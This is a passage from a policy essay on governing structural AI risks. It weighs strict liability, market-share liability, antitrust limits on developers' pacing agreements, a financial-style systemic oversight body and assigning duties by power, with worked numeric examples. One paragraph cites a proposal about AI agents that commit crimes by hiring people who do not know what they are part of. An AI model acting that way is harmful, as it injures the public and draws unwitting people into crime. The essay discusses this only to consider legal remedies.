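Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. This is a remedy for externalities. It would lead the monopolist in the earlier example to run the test that cost 10 and prevented 30 of harm.

The usual alternative to strict liability is negligence, under which a victim has to show that the company was careless. That is difficult when the whole industry has become careless, because the company can point out that it did what everyone else did. Courts can reject this defence. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tugs had none either, but the judges still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful precaution. Strict liability avoids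 the argument about custom because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

It still requires proof of causation, and for the five skipped tests the result depends on which rule the courts use. Suppose the long test costs a developer as much as paying for 150 late diagnoses, and three or more skipped tests still lead to 1,000 late diagnoses. Under the "but for" rule, nobody is liable if all five developers skip the test, so they have no reason to stop.

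Now suppose the courts hold every developer that skipped the test liable and divide the cost equally between them. If all five skip it, each pays for 200 late diagnoses, so any one of them would save money by testing. The same is true when four skip it (250 each) and when three do (about 333 each). When only two skip it, the hospitals' shared nurses catch the errors and nobody pays. Three developers therefore end up testing, and there are no late diagnoses. Liability can solve a problem of many hands even though, when all five developers were skipping the test, one of them testing alone would not have helped any patient.

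The main objection is that victims often can't prove where the harm came from, or can't collect compensation. If patients could trace only a quarter of the harm back to the monopolist, it would pay 7.5 and skip the test again. A developer worth $5 billion can't pay for a $100 billion disaster, though a law could require it to carry insurance. For a global catastrophe, a law would have to require payment in advance, as Tan proposes.

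Liability also puts no price on some structural harms. If employers paid a fixed sum per wrongful rejection, five that share a hiring model would pay the same damages as five with independent models, even though the shared model would shut thousands more people out of jobs at all five employers. Similarly, making a hospital pay for its late diagnoses would not supply the nurses it lacks.

Some proposals go beyond compensation to criminal liability. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people who don't know what they are taking part in. The agent has no legal guilt, the hired people have no criminal intent, and the user may be anonymous. Krook proposes strict-liability criminal offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. But a developer can do little about harms that arise from its own and its rivals' products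 together, so a criminal penalty for such harms would need a clear limit.

### Liability by market share

Sometimes a victim knows that one of several companies caused the harm but can't find out which. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. She said she had developed cancer because her mother took it during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. The Supreme Court of California ruled that if she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would be liable for damages in proportion to its market share. A company could avoid liability by proving that it couldn't have made the pills.

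This rule addresses externalities that can't be traced to one producer because several make the same product. It could apply to AI if, for example, criminals robbed pensioners using cloned voices, several companies sold nearly identical cloning tools, and the recordings didn't reveal which tool the criminals used. A company with 40% of the market would then pay 40% of the losses. Without the rule, only the criminals would owe anything.

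Courts need interchangeable products and reliable market shares to apply market-share liability, and they have mostly refused to extend it to goods that vary in how dangerous they are. AI models vary a lot, and it isn't obvious whether to measure a developer's share by revenue, users or number of answers, especially since some developers give their models away.

A more serious objection is that market-share liability can recreate the collective action problem, because it compensates victims but gives a firm little reason to be safer than its rivals. Suppose five firms have equal shares and each firm's tool causes 200 late diagnoses, so each firm pays for a fifth of the 1,000 total. If one firm runs the long test and eliminates its own errors, the total falls to 800 and its bill falls from 200 to 160. It saves 40, which is less than the 150 the test costs, and its four rivals save the other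 160 between them. Under ordinary liability, the firm would save the full 200, so it would run the test.

A court could reduce this problem by giving careful firms a discount, for instance by multiplying each firm's market share by its measured error rate. But a court with good enough information about every firm's errors to do this might be able to trace the harm directly. Hospitals with proper records, for example, know which tool ranked each letter, so they have little need for the market-share rule in *Sindell*.

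### Agreements between competitors

Developers could also address the race itself by agreeing to be careful together. An agreement needs all the close competitors to join and a way to check that they comply, as well as penalties if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. It also has to be legal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

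Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the engineers had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful. The argument for pacing AI is much the same as the engineers' argument.

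Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 acknowledged the difficulty and called for the government to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Some senators had already tried to put an exemption into law, Semafor reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

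Antitrust officials were mostly hostile to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because both could protect them from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

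Both sides may be right, because they are partly talking about different things. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The Mondaq article points out that this guidance doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Sharing information can be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve and requires binding limits on speed, which are the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal.

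Cooperation can fail even in an assurance game, because a developer most needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down, and their release plans are commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators could help by publicly confirming that a company is keeping its own commitments, without revealing its plans to competitors. The first step of Amodei's plan is to have these evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.

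Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Public support for slowing down is weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit could make executives more careful about what they say to one another. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to prevent antitrust uncertainty from deterring legitimate security work.

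The main objection to an exemption is that it could protect a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them", as CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports. Gomez runs a smaller competitor and so has an interest in the matter, but the worry is reasonable because firms that may legally agree to delay dangerous models could also agree to delay cheap ones.

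A government can avoid much of this difficulty by imposing the rule itself. Five firms are restraining competition if they agree among themselves on a twelve-month test, but not if a law requires the test. The agreement's advantage is that companies can act before a legislature does.

### A public body for the whole

Financial supervision offers a model for handling risks that no single company can see. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time. Suppose ten banks hold the same bonds, and each plans to sell 10 of them in an emergency. Each bank's supervisor approves the plan because the market can easily absorb 10. In an actual emergency, all ten banks sell, the market has to absorb 100 bonds, and the price collapses. Macroprudential supervision supplements bank-by-bank supervision with a body that looks at the ten plans together.

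For AI, such a body would mainly address failures that arise through connections between organizations, though it could also watch for lock-in. It could pool the records of the five employers that share a hiring model and identify good applicants whom all five reject. It could also count how many hospitals depend on the same model, test competitors' pricing agents together, or warn if too few people are training to check AI's work.

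A body responsible for structural risks would need information from every company, staff who understood it, and either powers of its own or someone obliged to respond to its recommendations. Financial bodies differ in their powers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can order regulators to limit risky mortgage lending. The European Systemic Risk Board can only issue warnings and recommendations, but those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't.

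Parts of a system for assessing combined risk from AI developers already exist. Bengio and colleagues survey risks across all developers, but they make no policy recommendations and have no powers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that US states exchange developers' confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would give states the material for a combined assessment but would not require anyone to make one.

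Canada has gone further and proposed a global "technology stability board" that would resemble the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. On 3 December 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the matter urgent but would not confirm that the board would be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

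The comparison with finance may mislead people about what the board would do. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Solomon said in September that the board would evaluate AI models before their release to check that they were aligned with their intended purpose. This is like examining banks one at a time. It could be very useful against faulty models, but it would not find the applicants whom five employers reject, because that problem appears only after all five have adopted the same model. A statement by 20 countries that month suggested a somewhat broader institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability. President Trump rejected global control of AI on the same day (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

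The main objection to a body responsible for the whole system is that its mistakes could affect the whole system. If it approved one testing method and every developer adopted it, they would all miss the same faults. A worldwide rule would also leave no countries with different rules for comparison. The body would depend on the largest developers for much of its information and perhaps for its staff, so they could come to influence it. Financial supervisors have similar problems, even though they can learn from centuries of banking crises, and an AI body would have no comparable history to draw on.

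### Whether duties should follow power

The four options suit different mechanisms, so a government could reasonably combine them. But it would still have to decide who does what about a structural risk. One attractive principle is that the actors with the power to change the structure should have the duty to prevent harm. These are the few who could change the situation for everyone, such as the health minister in the hospital case.

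This resembles the first of Young's grounds, and it separates prevention from blame. The firm that first cut its test may deserve the most blame, but if it now has a tenth of the market and its customers would leave, it is the wrong firm to rely on for a solution.

If duties follow power, infrastructure providers, such as companies that supply computing power, should have more responsibility than the Delphi panel's fairly low rating implies. Nearly all large developers depend on a small number of suppliers of advanced chips and data centers. By attaching conditions to that supply, these companies could bind developers that would never agree among themselves.

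But having the power to change a structure doesn't give someone the right to do it. Few people would want a chip company to decide by itself who may develop AI, especially as it profits from the race. A narrower duty would be better, such as reporting very large chip purchases to a public authority and enforcing limits set by a legislature. The principle could also encourage firms to hide their influence. If buying a third of all referral software brought new duties, a hospital chain might split its purchases between subsidiaries.

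The most powerful actor may also refuse to act. The US government has more power than anyone else over the leading American developers, but the present administration prefers voluntary measures. Citizens can then use the principle to decide whom to pressure, but it doesn't identify anyone to act in the government's place. In a race between countries, there may be nobody with power over the whole structure. The only duty left would be to try to create such a power, which is close to what Held and Collins recommend.

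*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that several layers of responsibility could protect against the failure of any one layer, but also warns of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a duty and none of them takes responsibility for it. The volunteer's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows how this can happen even when all the actors want the job done.

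Suppose several agencies could each warn the public about a danger. An agency loses 1 by giving the warning, and every agency loses 4 if nobody does. A single agency would always give the warning. With more than one, each would rather another agency did it. In the equilibrium where all agencies behave alike, each is indifferent between warning and staying silent, so the probability that all the others stay silent must be 1/4. With two agencies, each stays silent 25% of the time, and there is a 6% chance that nobody gives the warning. With five, each stays silent about 71% of the time, and that chance rises to 18%.

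The game also has equilibria in which one particular agency always gives the warning and the others rely on it. A law that names the agency can bring about such an equilibrium. The law hardly needs a penalty, because the agency knows that nobody else will act and would rather lose 1 by warning than lose 4 by staying silent. The loss from warning must stay small, so the agency needs enough staff and some protection from the companies and politicians it might embarrass.

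Shared responsibility therefore works best if one actor has the primary duty and the others have different ones. An AI law could require a named office to publish a yearly assessment of the combined effects of AI systems, developers to supply the data, and the responsible minister to act on the findings or explain publicly why not. As with Thompson's overseer, people would then know whom to blame if a harm went unnoticed.

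The two groups the panel considered most responsible, developers and governments, could still fail together. Developers under competitive pressure have a reason to lobby for weaker rules, and a government that wants its own companies to win has a reason to agree. The office that assesses the combined risk should therefore not depend on either for year-to-year funding or need their permission to publish.
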